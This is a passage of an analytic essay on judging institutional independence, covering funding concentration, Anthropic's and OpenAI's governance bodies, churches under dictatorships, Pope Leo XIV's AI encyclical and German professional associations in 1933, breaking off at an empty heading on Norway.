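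Six months is not long to replace a funder of that size. Ibison's *AI and countervailing power in the UK* reports that at a November 2024 workshop held by the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a British charity, people from unions, campaign groups and independent media described trouble raising money. If the search for a new funder takes eighteen months, the first charity needs 10.8 million in reserve, three times what it has. Cutting its costs by a quarter would make its present reserve last about ten months.

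These figures can make an institution look more independent than it is if its funders have something in common. Suppose twelve of the second charity's twenty funders made their money from shares in the same AI company. They might all cut their funding at the same time if the share price fell, or if the charity published something damaging about the company. Counting them as one funder gives 0.6² + 8 × 0.05² = 0.38, which is nearly as bad as the first charity's score.

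The sum should also include gifts in kind, such as the computing power and data that universities get from AI companies. A lab that pays its own salaries but runs every experiment on donated computing time has a large funder that its accounts don't list as a funder.

The terms of the money can matter as much as the amount. A funder who has paid five years in advance has much less hold than one who decides every January. (Auditors are usually in a worse position than either charity, because the organisation they examine chooses and pays them.)

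### Permission and property

Legal permission to exist is also a resource, and normally only the state can supply it. A test of independence should check whether registration expires, who can suspend it, whether an official can appoint an administrator to run the institution, and how easily it could lose its tax exemption. If a minister can close an association by signature, without having to give reasons to a court and wait for an order, the threat of closure can be enough to make the association comply.

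Pfeffer and Salancik suggest testing how vital something is by asking whether the organisation could keep working without it. An assessor can ask this about assets and records such as the bank account, the building, the membership list and the archive. An AI watchdog that stores its test results on servers rented from a company it tests could lose access to those results during a dispute. Keeping a copy in another country is cheap, but it helps only if someone there has the legal right to use it.

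### Members, purpose and record

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people unhappy with an organisation can either leave or complain, and that leaving can weaken complaint. He had noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though lorries competed with them, and suggested that the customers who would have complained loudest had switched to lorries. Similarly, when an association's leaders drift towards the government, the members who mind most may resign first, which speeds up the drift. Loyalty slows this because members who are attached to the association stay and argue for longer.

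It helps to know what members would lose by leaving and what they can do if they stay. A professional body whose members need its licence to work will keep them even if its leaders behave badly, so those members need contested elections or some other way to be heard. People who joined a campaign group with one click lose little by leaving, so half of them could leave within a week if membership became risky.

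Rules for changing a body's purpose can also be too loose or too strict. If a bare majority of the board can rewrite the purpose, so can anyone who captures the board, but if nobody can rewrite it, the body may end up guarding against a danger that no longer exists. The purpose can also change while the charter stays the same, as it did at Selznick's agency, so it's worth comparing the charter with last year's spending.

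The best evidence of an institution's independence is its conduct when its purpose clearly conflicted with its patron's interests. The relevant questions are whether it acted, whether its actions hurt those interests, and whether its leaders kept their jobs. Public complaints alone are weak evidence. Hirschman described officials in Lyndon Johnson's administration who opposed the Vietnam War but didn't resign. They became the official doubters, and their colleagues learned to expect and discount their objections. An institution that has never defied its patron is harder to judge, because it may be captured or may never have had a reason to fight.

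Defiance can also go badly wrong. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that they would not renew the Israeli licensee's licence. Boycotts, lawsuits and pension-fund divestments followed. Unilever couldn't easily remove the directors, but it owned the business, and in 2022 it overrode them and gave the licensee the right to sell the ice cream in Israel in perpetuity. It later spun off its ice-cream businesses. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) recounts the episode from a paper by the Harvard legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, who use it as a warning to AI companies.

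### A borderline case: Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a hard case for the test because the company created the trust to check itself. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, went public on 19 November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for the share sale, says that the trustees are meant to be independent and "financially disinterested", and to have backgrounds in fields such as AI safety and national security. The trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board.

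That means four of seven directors, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The founders helped choose the first trustees. Legal scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement is something of a gamble on the trustees' character. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous loops (2026).

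A group that controls most of a board's seats can still lack a majority of votes if one of those seats is empty. One of the four directors on the trust's side resigned in May 2026, and loops found the seat still empty on 7 October. That left three directors from the trust and three others. Under the company's certificate at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, normally broke ties, so he would have decided a vote that split along those lines. The trust could have restored its majority at any point by filling the seat.

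The trust's power also weakens another safeguard, the independence of the nominating committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Nasdaq's rules exempt Anthropic from having a fully independent committee because the trust controls the board, and that Anthropic is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee.

The trust does fairly well on financial independence. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that trustees are not allowed to hold Anthropic stock directly. The Information reports that they earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. A fixed fee is better than shares because it doesn't make trustees richer when a risky product sells well. But it could still make them reluctant to start a dispute that might lose them the post, especially if they have little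 other income.

Outside board elections, the trust has few formal powers. The seven co-founders' holding company owns a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Each founder gets one vote on how to use the share. If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes generally follow those of the ordinary shareholders, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). The founders lose this control if the number of them in the holding company stays below three for 90 days.

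The trust has no authority over strategy or daily management, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that it can't dismiss the chief executive directly. It has to work through the directors it elects, and replacing them may take longer than launching a product. Frazier had seen no explicit requirement that the board decide whether to release a dangerous model. The trust gets advance notice of some actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, but depends on Anthropic to give that notice.

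The power to amend the arrangement is the weakest point. An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, warned that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, on terms that Anthropic had not published. Fried and Reiter's paper, which predates Anthropic's S-1 filing, says that a supermajority of investors could end the trust and remove its directors. After reading the filing, Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Lichtenberg reports that the trust's power has no end date but can be amended, and Stokel-Walker reports that changes need substantial agreement from several parties.

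If Mowshowitz is right, the trust's safety from the founders depends on the employees. The precedent at OpenAI is discouraging. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts that the staff, who held valuable equity, joined the main investor, Microsoft, in pressing for his return.

Anthropic's trust has no public record of defying the company, and Fried considers it untested. On the present evidence, it is fairly independent of outside investors but much less independent of the founders, at least while they agree with each other and have the employees' support. That should change as founders leave. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company eventually, although he thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. For now, it is closer to an internal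 check with outside members than to an independent institution.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The non-profit OpenAI Foundation has stronger formal powers. It can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. These powers rest on a memorandum with California's attorney general, so an official outside the company has a say in any change to them.

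The foundation does worse on separation. Stokel-Walker reports that the foundation holds a 26% stake in the business and that many of its directors also sit on the commercial board. OpenAI has made exceptions to this overlap. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the commercial board's meetings but cannot vote. Fried is unimpressed, arguing that Altman selected the current board.

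Unlike Anthropic's trust, OpenAI's non-profit board has defied its company's chief executive. It had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but he was back within days because nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the company couldn't do without their labour. Automation would weaken that kind of threat, which could help a future board or leave a chief executive with one fewer group to satisfy.

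### Trade-offs

Few bodies can do well on every question, because some protections undermine others.

A body with one headquarters can respond within an hour, but a patron has to win over only one set of leaders to capture it. A body made up of many local branches is slower to respond but harder to capture. Suppose an association's president gives in to pressure 30% of the time. If fifteen branches decided by majority instead, and each gave in 30% of the time regardless of what the others did, a majority would give in only about 5% of the time. That advantage shrinks if all fifteen branches rely on the same funder. Having many branches also makes secrets harder to protect. If every branch holds a list of informants, the chance that at least one gives it up is over 99%. A body could sensibly spread its decisions across branches while keeping its sensitive records in very few hands.

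An endowment frees an institution from its funders, but it is easy to freeze or tax, and leaders who look after a large one may become cautious. What the endowment consists of also matters. The OpenAI Foundation is rich largely because it owns part of the company it oversees, so a decision that hurts the company also hurts the foundation. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential profits. A foundation with the same sum in a broad mix of investments would risk less by being strict with the company.

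Secrecy can protect members, sources and frank discussion, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether a body is independent. Days before Anthropic's filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reported that the terms governing the company's trust remained undisclosed, even though the trust could fill board seats and block important decisions. loops argued that Anthropic should publish both the trust agreement and a voting agreement that might bind the trust in its choice of directors. That seems right, because publishing the rules on who can remove a trustee endangers nobody, and a body can do so while keeping its deliberations private.

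### Whom an independent body answers to

A body that nobody can appoint, fund or dissolve may also be impossible to correct. Its leaders could be wrong, lazy, or mainly interested in looking after their own members, as when a profession uses its licensing power to keep fees high. Fried makes this complaint about the directors of Ben & Jerry's. He thinks Anthropic's design is better because investors could end the trust, so the trustees will back off if investors object strongly enough.

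Letting investors shut down the trust makes it answer to the wrong people, because they have money riding on the decisions it exists to check. Trustees who expect dismissal if they go too far will probably be more careful, but they can instead answer after the event to people with no stake in the decision, under rules everyone knew beforehand. For example, a court might remove a trustee for fraud or neglect but not for an unwelcome vote. Fixed terms, outside audits and published reasons also make it easier to catch leaders who serve themselves, without telling them what to decide.

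A body that can only block or reveal things does less harm when it errs than one that can give orders, though wrongly blocking a security fix could still do serious harm. If several bodies with different members and funders watch the same actor, none of them needs exceptional judgment. Wherever the answer to a test question is "nobody", an assessor should ask who would notice if the leaders began to serve their own interests.

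### What country scores can and can't show

All of this takes time, so an assessor comparing many countries may look for a ready-made number. The best-known source is Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg. For each country and year, V-Dem asks several experts to rate how far the government controls which civil society organisations may enter public life, how severely it represses them, and how widely people take part in them. A statistical model adjusts for experts who are stricter or more lenient than others, and V-Dem combines the three ratings into a core civil society index. V-Dem also has separate ratings for the repression of religious organisations and the autonomy of universities.

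The scores are useful for spotting changes over decades and for seeing how much room a government leaves to organisations in general, but they don't show which organisations are independent. A country where one church is free and the government runs every union could get the same middling score as a country where every organisation is half free. The civil society ratings also mainly measure how the state behaves. If two AI companies paid for most of a country's campaign groups, the government might still get a top score because it left those groups alone.

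*The AI Power Disparity Index*, a 2025 proposal by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, could fill part of this gap by tracking the power of groups such as technology companies, academia and civil society, rather than of countries. So far they have set out a conceptual framework and suggested that panels of experts settle the details. They also warn against treating power as a single number or reducing it to resources such as money. The same warning applies to the funding index, because a charity that scores 0.05 can still have a president whom the minister chose.

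For a particular institution, V-Dem's ratings are most useful for judging who can dissolve it. If experts report that the government decides which organisations may exist, even a very good charter offers little protection.

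## When religious bodies hold out and when they are taken over

Some religious bodies do unusually well on tests of independence, and the Catholic Church is the clearest example. Its doctrine doesn't come from any government, so governments can't revoke it. The pope, based in Rome, chooses its bishops, at least in principle. Its members meet every week and can see who else came. Under a dictatorship, Mass can be the only large gathering that needs no permit. The Church owns buildings where people can meet, print leaflets and store records. It has about 1.4 billion members across most of the world, so a government that jails a bishop will face complaints from abroad.

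Rulers have found ways around all of this. They promote clergy who interpret doctrine their way, demand a say over bishops, recruit informers, confiscate buildings and call churches' foreign ties treason. Some churches have cooperated without pressure. Maria Stephan, Chenoweth's co-author on civil resistance, writes in America (2026) that the Vatican allied itself with Mussolini, and that some of the hierarchy were complicit in the crimes of the Argentine junta.

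*Do Catholic Churches Defend Democracy?* (Lotfy, 2025) covers 59 cases since the 1990s in which a national Catholic church faced allegations that a government had manipulated an election. The churches resisted in 32% of cases, called for peace in 34% and took no stance in 34%. Calling for peace tends to help whoever rigged the election, even if it sounds neutral, because they are usually already in office and gain if everyone goes home.

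### Why some churches resist

The political scientist Daniel Philpott attributes the difference to how separate a religious body's authority is from the state's, and to its "political theology", meaning its ideas about legitimate government and justice. Philpott (2007) bases this on comparisons across religions, regions and states in *Explaining the Political Ambivalence of Religion*. In *Christianity and Democracy*, an earlier essay on the Catholic countries that became democratic from the 1970s onwards, he found that the Church had most influence where it was separate from the state in its governance, its links abroad, its domestic alliances and its identification with the nation. He rates its influence as strong in Poland, Lithuania, Spain, the Philippines and Brazil, and weak in Argentina. A weakness of this method is that a scholar who already knows the outcome may find it easier to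 see separation in the churches that resisted.

The theological half of the argument rests on better evidence than a handful of national histories. Until the 1960s the Church taught that "error has no rights", so a Catholic state should restrict other faiths. The Second Vatican Council (1962–65) reversed this and endorsed religious freedom. *Preaching Democracy* (Andersen and Jensen, 2019) treats the council as a surprise change in doctrine and finds that democracy then advanced more where Catholicism was stronger. No single region drove the result. The method can't fully isolate the council's effect, because other things also happened to Catholic countries in those decades.

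The Second Vatican Council nearly failed to produce the doctrine that later troubled dictators, which depended partly on who could nominate members of the drafting committees. The Curia, the Vatican's administration, had drawn up a list of its preferred candidates. Cardinal Achille Liénart of Lille asked for a day's delay so that bishops could circulate other names, and the committees they elected were far more diverse.

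In *Rendering unto Caesar*, Anthony Gill offered a less flattering theory, that bishops behave somewhat like the managers of a firm that is losing customers. He compared twelve Latin American countries and argued that where Protestants and spiritist groups were winning over poor Catholics, bishops championed the poor and turned against military rulers to keep those Catholics in the Church. Where there was little competition, bishops stayed on good terms with the generals. Gill also ran a statistical test, but it covered only twelve countries, so reclassifying one or two could change the result.

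Medilien and Steigenga (2025), in *Understanding the Catholic Church's Behavior Under the Dictatorships*, argue that the timing doesn't fit the theory that competition from Protestants pushed Catholic bishops away from the state. Chile's Protestants grew from 63,400 to 418,380 between 1930 and 1960, but there were still fewer than six of them for every hundred Catholics. The Chilean and Brazilian churches had already begun working more closely with ordinary members in the 1920s, largely because they were short of priests. Competition can also push bishops towards the state. Argentina's bishops asked the government for help against Protestants, and Juan Perón's government took Protestant programmes off the radio. Medilien and Steigenga conclude that each church mostly carried on as it had before its dictatorship. That seems right for these three countries, but it doesn't explain how a church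 acquires good habits.

Newer data support a weaker version of Gill's idea. *Religious Institutions’ Stances towards Autocratization in the Post-Third Wave Period* (Lotfy, 2023) examined 52 dominant religious institutions of various faiths and found that those with a stronger monopoly were less likely to oppose a ruler's efforts to stay in power. Institutions that had supported democracy in the past were more likely to oppose such efforts, but this history made less difference when they had a strong monopoly.

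In *Weapons of the Meek*, Anna Grzymala-Busse argues that governments listen to some churches and ignore others because of differences in moral authority, meaning the public belief that a church represents the nation's interest. She scored church influence on five policy issues, including abortion and divorce, in 28 mostly Christian democracies. The Irish church scored 8 out of 10 and the Polish church 7, while the Italian church scored 4 and the French church 0. Three-quarters of Poles told pollsters that being Catholic is important to being Polish. In France the figure was 17%. The pattern has exceptions, such as Bulgaria, where 76% linked faith and nation but the church scored only 3.

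According to Grzymala-Busse, churches with high moral authority gain the most influence by working behind the scenes, through joint commissions with parliament, ministerial consultations and the vetting of officials. Open alliances with a party reduce that authority. Her evidence concerns influence in democracies, so it can't show that such a church would defy a dictator. Behind-the-scenes access is also tempting, and a government would offer it to a church it wanted to co-opt. Because the deal is covert, members can't easily tell what their bishops gave in return.

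### Poland and Chile

The Polish church built its authority through what Grzymala-Busse and Slater (2018) call "fusion by struggle," in which a church comes to stand for the nation by confronting a hostile state or foreign occupier on the nation's behalf. The decisive fight with the communists was over appointments. In February 1953 the government decreed that it had to approve every significant church post. The bishops, led by Cardinal Stefan Wyszyński, refused to accept this. The government arrested Wyszyński that September and held him until the political crisis of October 1956. Under the compromise that followed, the Church proposed its own bishops and the government could object. The party reportedly turned down several candidates for Kraków before it accepted Karol Wojtyła (Pope John Paul II from 1978), whom it expected to be easier to handle.

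Pope John Paul II visited Poland for nine days in June 1979 and drew millions of people. Parishes organised much of the visit themselves, and Poles saw how many others shared their views. Solidarity, the independent trade union, emerged from strikes the following summer and soon had about ten million members. Stephan calls the Church its moral and organisational backbone, which slightly overstates the bishops' role. Wyszyński urged the strikers to be moderate, and when the army imposed martial law in December 1981, his successor, Józef Glemp, appealed above all against bloodshed. But churches then became places where people could collect aid, hear banned speakers and stay in touch. Secret policemen murdered the most outspoken priest, Jerzy Popiełuszko, in 1984. In 1989 church representatives attended the talks that led to partly free elections, which Solidarity won.

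The Church did all this despite heavy infiltration. A common estimate is that the secret police recruited at least a tenth of the clergy. In 2007 a new archbishop of Warsaw resigned after admitting to past contacts with the secret police. An institution can evidently survive many informers if they don't control its appointments.

Chile's bishops at first accepted the coup of September 1973, expecting it to be a brief intervention. But within weeks the Catholic archbishop of Santiago, Raúl Silva Henríquez, had joined Protestant and Jewish leaders in setting up a committee to help prisoners' families. In late 1975 General Augusto Pinochet demanded that Silva close it. Silva did so, and in January 1976 he opened the Vicariate of Solidarity, which did the same work with many of the same people. Unlike the committee, which was an association the government could dissolve, the Vicariate was part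 of the archdiocese. Closing it would have meant attacking the Church itself, while Pinochet was presenting himself as a defender of Christian civilisation.

The Vicariate's lawyers filed thousands of petitions asking courts to produce missing people. Judges rejected nearly all of them, but every petition recorded a name, a date and a place. The files informed foreign governments and the UN, and after the dictatorship ended in 1990 they became a main source for the official truth commission. Foreign churches and foundations provided most of the funding. The work was still dangerous, and in 1985 police officers murdered José Manuel Parada, who ran one of the Vicariate's archives.

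Chile is probably the better model for anyone planning for powerful AI. The Polish church's moral appeal had force partly because Solidarity's members ran the shipyards, mines and steelworks, and a government with automated industry could have waited out their strikes. Chile's Vicariate relied on legal standing, trusted records, protected premises and money from abroad, which depend much less on anyone's labour. But it saved far fewer people than a successful strike wave might have, and Pinochet stayed in power for 14 years after it opened.

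### Germany, Russia and China

German Protestants lost control of much of their church through its own elections. Their 28 regional churches had no authority abroad to appeal to and had long been loyal to the state, which collected the church tax. In July 1933 the churches held elections in which nearly any baptised adult could vote. Hitler endorsed a pro-Nazi faction, the German Christians, on the radio the night before. People who seldom attended church turned out to vote for it, and it won by a landslide. Its candidate, Ludwig Müller, became national bishop, and the largest regional church barred people of Jewish descent from the clergy.

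Pastor Martin Niemöller organised a league of objectors that included more than a third of Protestant pastors at its peak. In May 1934 the opposition, now called the Confessing Church, declared at Barmen that the church could not hand over its message to a political ideology. That autumn Müller's officials put the bishops of Bavaria and Württemberg under house arrest. Their parishioners protested in large numbers, and Hitler reinstated them. Because open seizure had failed, the regime set up committees that offered moderates a compromise, put officials in charge of church budgets, and arrested those who held out. The opposition split over whether to work with the committees. It had mostly been defending the church's own freedom, and it said very little in public on behalf of Jews who had not been baptised.

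State pay and national organisation don't fully explain this, since Norway's Lutheran bishops were also state officials, yet they resigned their posts together in 1942. Many German pastors had welcomed Hitler as an enemy of communism and the Weimar Republic.

From 1721 the tsars ran the Russian Orthodox Church through a council supervised by a lay official. The church regained its own head, the patriarch, only in November 1917, days after the Bolsheviks took power. The Bolsheviks confiscated its property, arrested Patriarch Tikhon and sponsored a breakaway "Living Church". In 1927 Metropolitan Sergius, the acting head, pledged loyalty to the Soviet state, hoping to save what remained of the church. The state killed tens of thousands of clergy and active believers anyway, and by 1939 only four active bishops were still free.

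In 1943 Stalin needed the Russian Orthodox Church's support for the war. He met its three senior bishops and allowed them to elect a patriarch, Sergius. A security-police colonel ran the new government office that supervised the church. The church regained its seminaries and thousands of parishes, and for decades its leaders assured foreigners that Soviet believers were free. The church survived by giving up part of its purpose, though it's hard to say what better choice Sergius had.

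The Russian Orthodox Church's support for the state is less excusable today because its bishops no longer face execution. Since 1991 the Russian state has returned church property and given the church a privileged place in schools and the army. Patriarch Kirill has blessed the invasion of Ukraine, and in September 2022 he preached that dying in the line of duty there washes away a soldier's sins. Nearly 300 clergy signed an appeal for peace in March 2022. A church court later defrocked a Moscow priest, Ioann Koval, for changing the word "victory" to "peace" in a prayer that Kirill had ordered. The Patriarch of Constantinople, who is outside Moscow's control, restored him to the priesthood. Koval found refuge through a shared Orthodox faith, but policy in Moscow did not change.

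China's communists tried to cut Catholics' ties to Rome altogether. In 1957 they set up the Catholic Patriotic Association, which supervised a church independent of Rome and soon consecrated its own bishops. Catholics loyal to the pope formed an underground church, and for sixty years China had two rival sets of bishops. In September 2018 the Vatican and Beijing signed a provisional agreement on appointments, but they have never published the text. By most accounts the Chinese side selects candidates and the pope has the final say. They renewed the agreement for two years in 2020, for another two in 2022, and for four in October 2024.

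Defenders of the Vatican's agreement with Beijing point out that Chinese Catholics no longer have to choose between a legal bishop and one in communion with Rome, which is a real gain for people who mostly want the sacraments. But the agreement looks weak as a safeguard of independence. In April 2023 Beijing moved Bishop Shen Bin to Shanghai without the pope's consent. Pope Francis objected, then made the appointment himself three months later. The pope's veto offers little protection if he approves what Beijing has already done. The Vatican has little other leverage, because leaving the agreement would hurt the priests and parishioners who trusted it.

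Church and state each had a say in choosing bishops in both Poland and China, but the arrangements were nearly opposite. In Poland the Church proposed names and the state could object, so every bishop was someone the Church wanted. In China the state's side proposes names, so the pope chooses from people the party already finds acceptable. Someone negotiating over seats on a watchdog should therefore push harder for the right to nominate than for the right to veto.

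The Polish, German, Soviet and Chinese governments each sponsored a friendly faction inside the church. Poland's "patriot priests" gained little influence because the bishops stayed united, most lay people followed them, and Rome had the authority to decide who was a bishop. German Protestants had no comparable authority. But institutional design doesn't explain everything. Polish communists after 1956 were much less murderous than Stalin, and no rule on appointments would have saved Patriarch Tikhon's church from mass executions.

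Religious bodies are also more effective when they work with other groups. Stephan describes how Zambia's Catholic bishops worked with Protestant and evangelical churches and lawyers' associations in 2001 to stop President Frederick Chiluba from seeking an illegal third term. He left office on time. Churches took both sides in South Korea, where Catholics helped to counter the far-right evangelicals who rallied for President Yoon after he declared martial law.

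### *Magnifica Humanitas*

On 25 May 2026 Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical (a letter setting out teaching for the whole Church), and devoted it to AI. He took his name from Leo XIII, whose 1891 encyclical on industrial labour began modern Catholic social teaching.

Paragraphs 68 to 72 concern subsidiarity, the principle that higher authorities should not take over what individuals, families, communities and associations can do. Pius XI gave it its classic form in 1931, when the obvious danger was an overbearing state. Leo keeps that meaning, writing that the state should step in when necessary but without permanently replacing "intermediary organizations", a phrase close to Montesquieu's intermediate powers. He also extends the principle to the digital world, where, he writes, "the highest level is not the State, but rather major economic and technological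 actors", because they control the expertise, the data and the conditions on which everyone else takes part.

A company that is the higher authority has the duties of one. Leo says it must not impose its systems from above, and he asks for independent checks, transparency about algorithms, fair access to data and ways to appeal. He says states and international bodies should write rules that give schools, universities, religious institutions and associations a voice. In paragraph 109 he says communities must be able to make choices and corrections, not just supervise after others have set the standards.

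Subsidiarity sends each decision to the lowest level that can handle it, which gives independent institutions a principled claim against companies as well as governments. But no parish or union can train a frontier model, and the principle doesn't settle what say they should have in how others train one. A school, for example, can decide whether pupils use a chatbot, but whether it should also have a say in how the developer trains that chatbot, and through whom, is a question of institutional design.

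Leo is more direct about the values that developers build into their models. He argues in paragraph 107 that making AI more moral is not enough if its morality is "determined by a few". He also applies the principles to the Church, asking for participatory bodies that are "genuine, rather than merely nominal" and for regular reviews of how clergy use their authority. The Church could use these checks because it answers to almost nobody outside, and its handling of sexual abuse showed the harm that can result.

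### What an encyclical can change

An encyclical does not bind companies or governments. The history of the Second Vatican Council suggests that church teaching matters when national churches act on it. Argentina's bishops signed the same documents as Chile's but then sided with their country's generals. So the encyclical's effect will probably vary a great deal between countries, depending on what bishops, schools and lay people do with it.

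Catholic hospitals, which treat about one in seven hospital patients in the United States, could write Pope Leo's demands for independent checks and appeals into their contracts with AI suppliers. Individual workers might also cite his text. America's podcast episode *Anna Rowlands on the 'Magnifica Humanitas' debates* (2026) discussed whether workers can use it to justify a religious exemption from using AI. American law requires employers to accommodate sincere religious beliefs unless the burden on the business would be substantial. An exemption would protect the worker's conscience, but the employer could give the task to someone else, so exemptions would act as a check only if many people claimed them.

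The more immediate effect has been on political language. Catholic policy experts told Flores (2026), in *Pope Leo XIV’s Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill*, that the encyclical was shaping conversations in Congress and could help bring about rules to protect children and workers. McLellan (2026) reports in *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical* that both men had endorsed it by late August. *Pope Leo XIV’s New AI Encyclical Is Already Making a Dent*, from the newsletter Letters from Leo, credits the encyclical with a larger effect, noting that President Trump signed a shelved order on AI within days. The newsletter's coverage favors the pope, and the timing alone is weak evidence that the encyclical prompted the order.

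The US government's response was divided. Vice-President J.D. Vance, a Catholic convert with close ties to the technology industry, called the encyclical "profound", according to The Straits Times' *US V-P Vance hails Pope Leo’s AI encyclical as ‘profound’*. At the time, the administration and the pope disagreed about the war with Iran and mass deportations. Mint's *'Orwell foretold in 1984'* reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, agreed that AI should serve people but asked what would stop governments with sweeping powers over AI from using it to censor and control citizens. His question is fair, especially if heads of government are the larger risk, as nonplus estimates. Leo answers that the state should protect intermediary bodies without absorbing them, which is the right aim but relies on states to restrain themselves.

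Dean Ball, who helped write the administration's AI plan and later left, complained that the encyclical put the Church in the "awkward role of the European technocratic regulatory advocate" and avoided the question of what makes people special once machines out-think them (quoted in Letters from Leo's *'The Grand Humbling'*). If many believers come to agree, the Church would be using up its religious authority on policy advice that others can give. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, said by contrast that the Vatican can and must help to mobilise society.

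Leo repeated his case to Catholic legislators in August. Gioino (2026), in *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'*, quotes Christopher Hale, a political consultant and founder of Letters from Leo, as saying that the pope "cannot be bought off" and can't be indicted or deported. The pope is hard to threaten, but the Church is easier to threaten because American Catholics are the largest national group of donors to the pope's annual collection, and American bishops run schools and charities that deal with the government every day.

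### Sharing a stage with Anthropic

Pope Leo presented the encyclical at the Vatican alongside cardinals, theologians and Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. Olah said that AI developers work under incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing, and that the world needs religious communities, civil society, scholars and governments to push events in a better direction, according to NHPR's *Pope Leo takes aim at big tech in sweeping encyclical on AI*.

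It was also excellent publicity for a company that presents itself as the ethical one and that sold shares to the public six months later. Recognition is a common means of co-optation, and here the church gave it to a company it watches. The company may also have influenced the church. Leo writes that AI systems are more "cultivated" than "built", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has credited Olah with a very similar line. The description is accurate and common among researchers, so it does no harm in itself, but a church with few AI experts of its own will tend to learn about AI from whoever offers to teach it.

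The encyclical doesn't read as if Anthropic had captured its author. NHPR interprets the line about morality "determined by a few" as a reference to companies that write ethical constitutions for their models, as Anthropic does. Leo also defends slowing AI's adoption and breaking monopolistic control. But Anthropic already supports a good deal of regulation, and much of the encyclical therefore did it no harm. A better test of the Vatican's independence will come when it has reason to criticise Anthropic by name. Until then, the Vatican could lower the risk of capture by inviting rival companies and the industry's critics to the same stage, and by disclosing any money, free software or staff time it accepts from AI developers.

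In 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body, launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics, with Microsoft and IBM among the first signatories. Jewish and Muslim representatives joined in 2023, and leaders of several Asian religions signed at Hiroshima in 2024. The Call's principles, such as transparency and inclusion, are broad enough that companies could sign without changing much. Southern Baptists, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, passed a resolution on AI in 2023. In May 2025 two prominent evangelical pastors, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote to President Trump supporting useful AI tools but opposing autonomous machines that are smarter than people and that nobody can control. Evangelicals are a large part of Trump's support, so the letter may carry more weight in his White House than a papal encyclical, but they also have more to lose by pressing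 him.

Most of these traditions have no single leader, so a government can't take over all of Sunni Islam or Judaism by choosing one person. But it can put the clergy in its own country on its payroll. Turkey's directorate of religious affairs, for example, employs the country's imams and issues the Friday sermon.

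## When professions hold out and when they give way

Doctors, lawyers and engineers usually belong to an association that the law has put in charge of their profession. The association typically decides who may enter the profession, through exams and a register, and writes a code of conduct. It also typically disciplines members who break the code, and can end a career by striking someone off the register. It usually benefits, too, from laws that require a member's signature for certain acts, such as publishing a company's accounts or detaining a psychiatric patient in hospital.

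These powers can restrain a government. A lawyer under pressure to drop a client can point to the profession's code, and a doctor who declines to certify a prisoner as fit for interrogation can say that she would lose her licence if she agreed. Chile's medical association disciplined doctors in the 1980s for taking part in torture under Pinochet.

The same powers are just as useful to a government that gets hold of them. By controlling the register, it can put its opponents out of work without arresting anyone. Codes tend to contain vague phrases about the dignity of the profession, which a disciplinary panel friendly to the government can use against a critical speech. A doctor's signature can make an abuse look like routine medicine. A government often doesn't need to infiltrate the association, because the association's powers come from a statute that parliament can rewrite.

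### Germany, 1933

German doctors and lawyers lost control of their associations months before Hitler's allies won control of the Protestant churches in church elections. On 24 March 1933, less than two months after Hitler took office, the two main medical associations accepted the head of the Nazi doctors' league as their commissioner. The league had fewer than 3,000 members that January, when Germany had about 50,000 doctors. On 22 April the government barred most Jewish doctors from treating patients with public health insurance, who provided most doctors' income. About one in six German doctors was Jewish or of Jewish descent.

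A law of 7 April 1933 let the government bar Jewish lawyers from practising, with exemptions for those who had practised since before August 1914, fought at the front or lost a father or son in the war. Prussia, Germany's largest state, had about 11,800 lawyers and classed about 3,400 of them as Jewish. Around 2,000 of those 3,400 were still practising a year later, and in 1938 the government barred nearly all who remained. The national lawyers' association let its Jewish board members resign, joined the Nazi lawyers' league in May 1933 and dissolved itself around the end of the year.

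Fear explains some of this. Stormtroopers had driven Jewish judges and lawyers out of the courthouse in Breslau in March. But many members also gained from the purge. Young doctors had been waiting for insurance posts, and each exclusion opened one. A lawyer who objected would have risked his career to defend colleagues whose clients he stood to gain. Others agreed with the new government, and about 45% of doctors eventually joined the Nazi party.

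The regime then relied heavily on doctors' authority. From 1934, special courts of one judge and two doctors ordered the sterilisation of people with supposedly hereditary conditions, and surgeons sterilised about 400,000 people. In 1940 and 1941, doctors marked forms to select asylum patients for murder, and the programme killed around 70,000. Requiring a professional's signature can therefore fail as a check on power, because members of a captured profession may keep signing.

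### Norway, 1942

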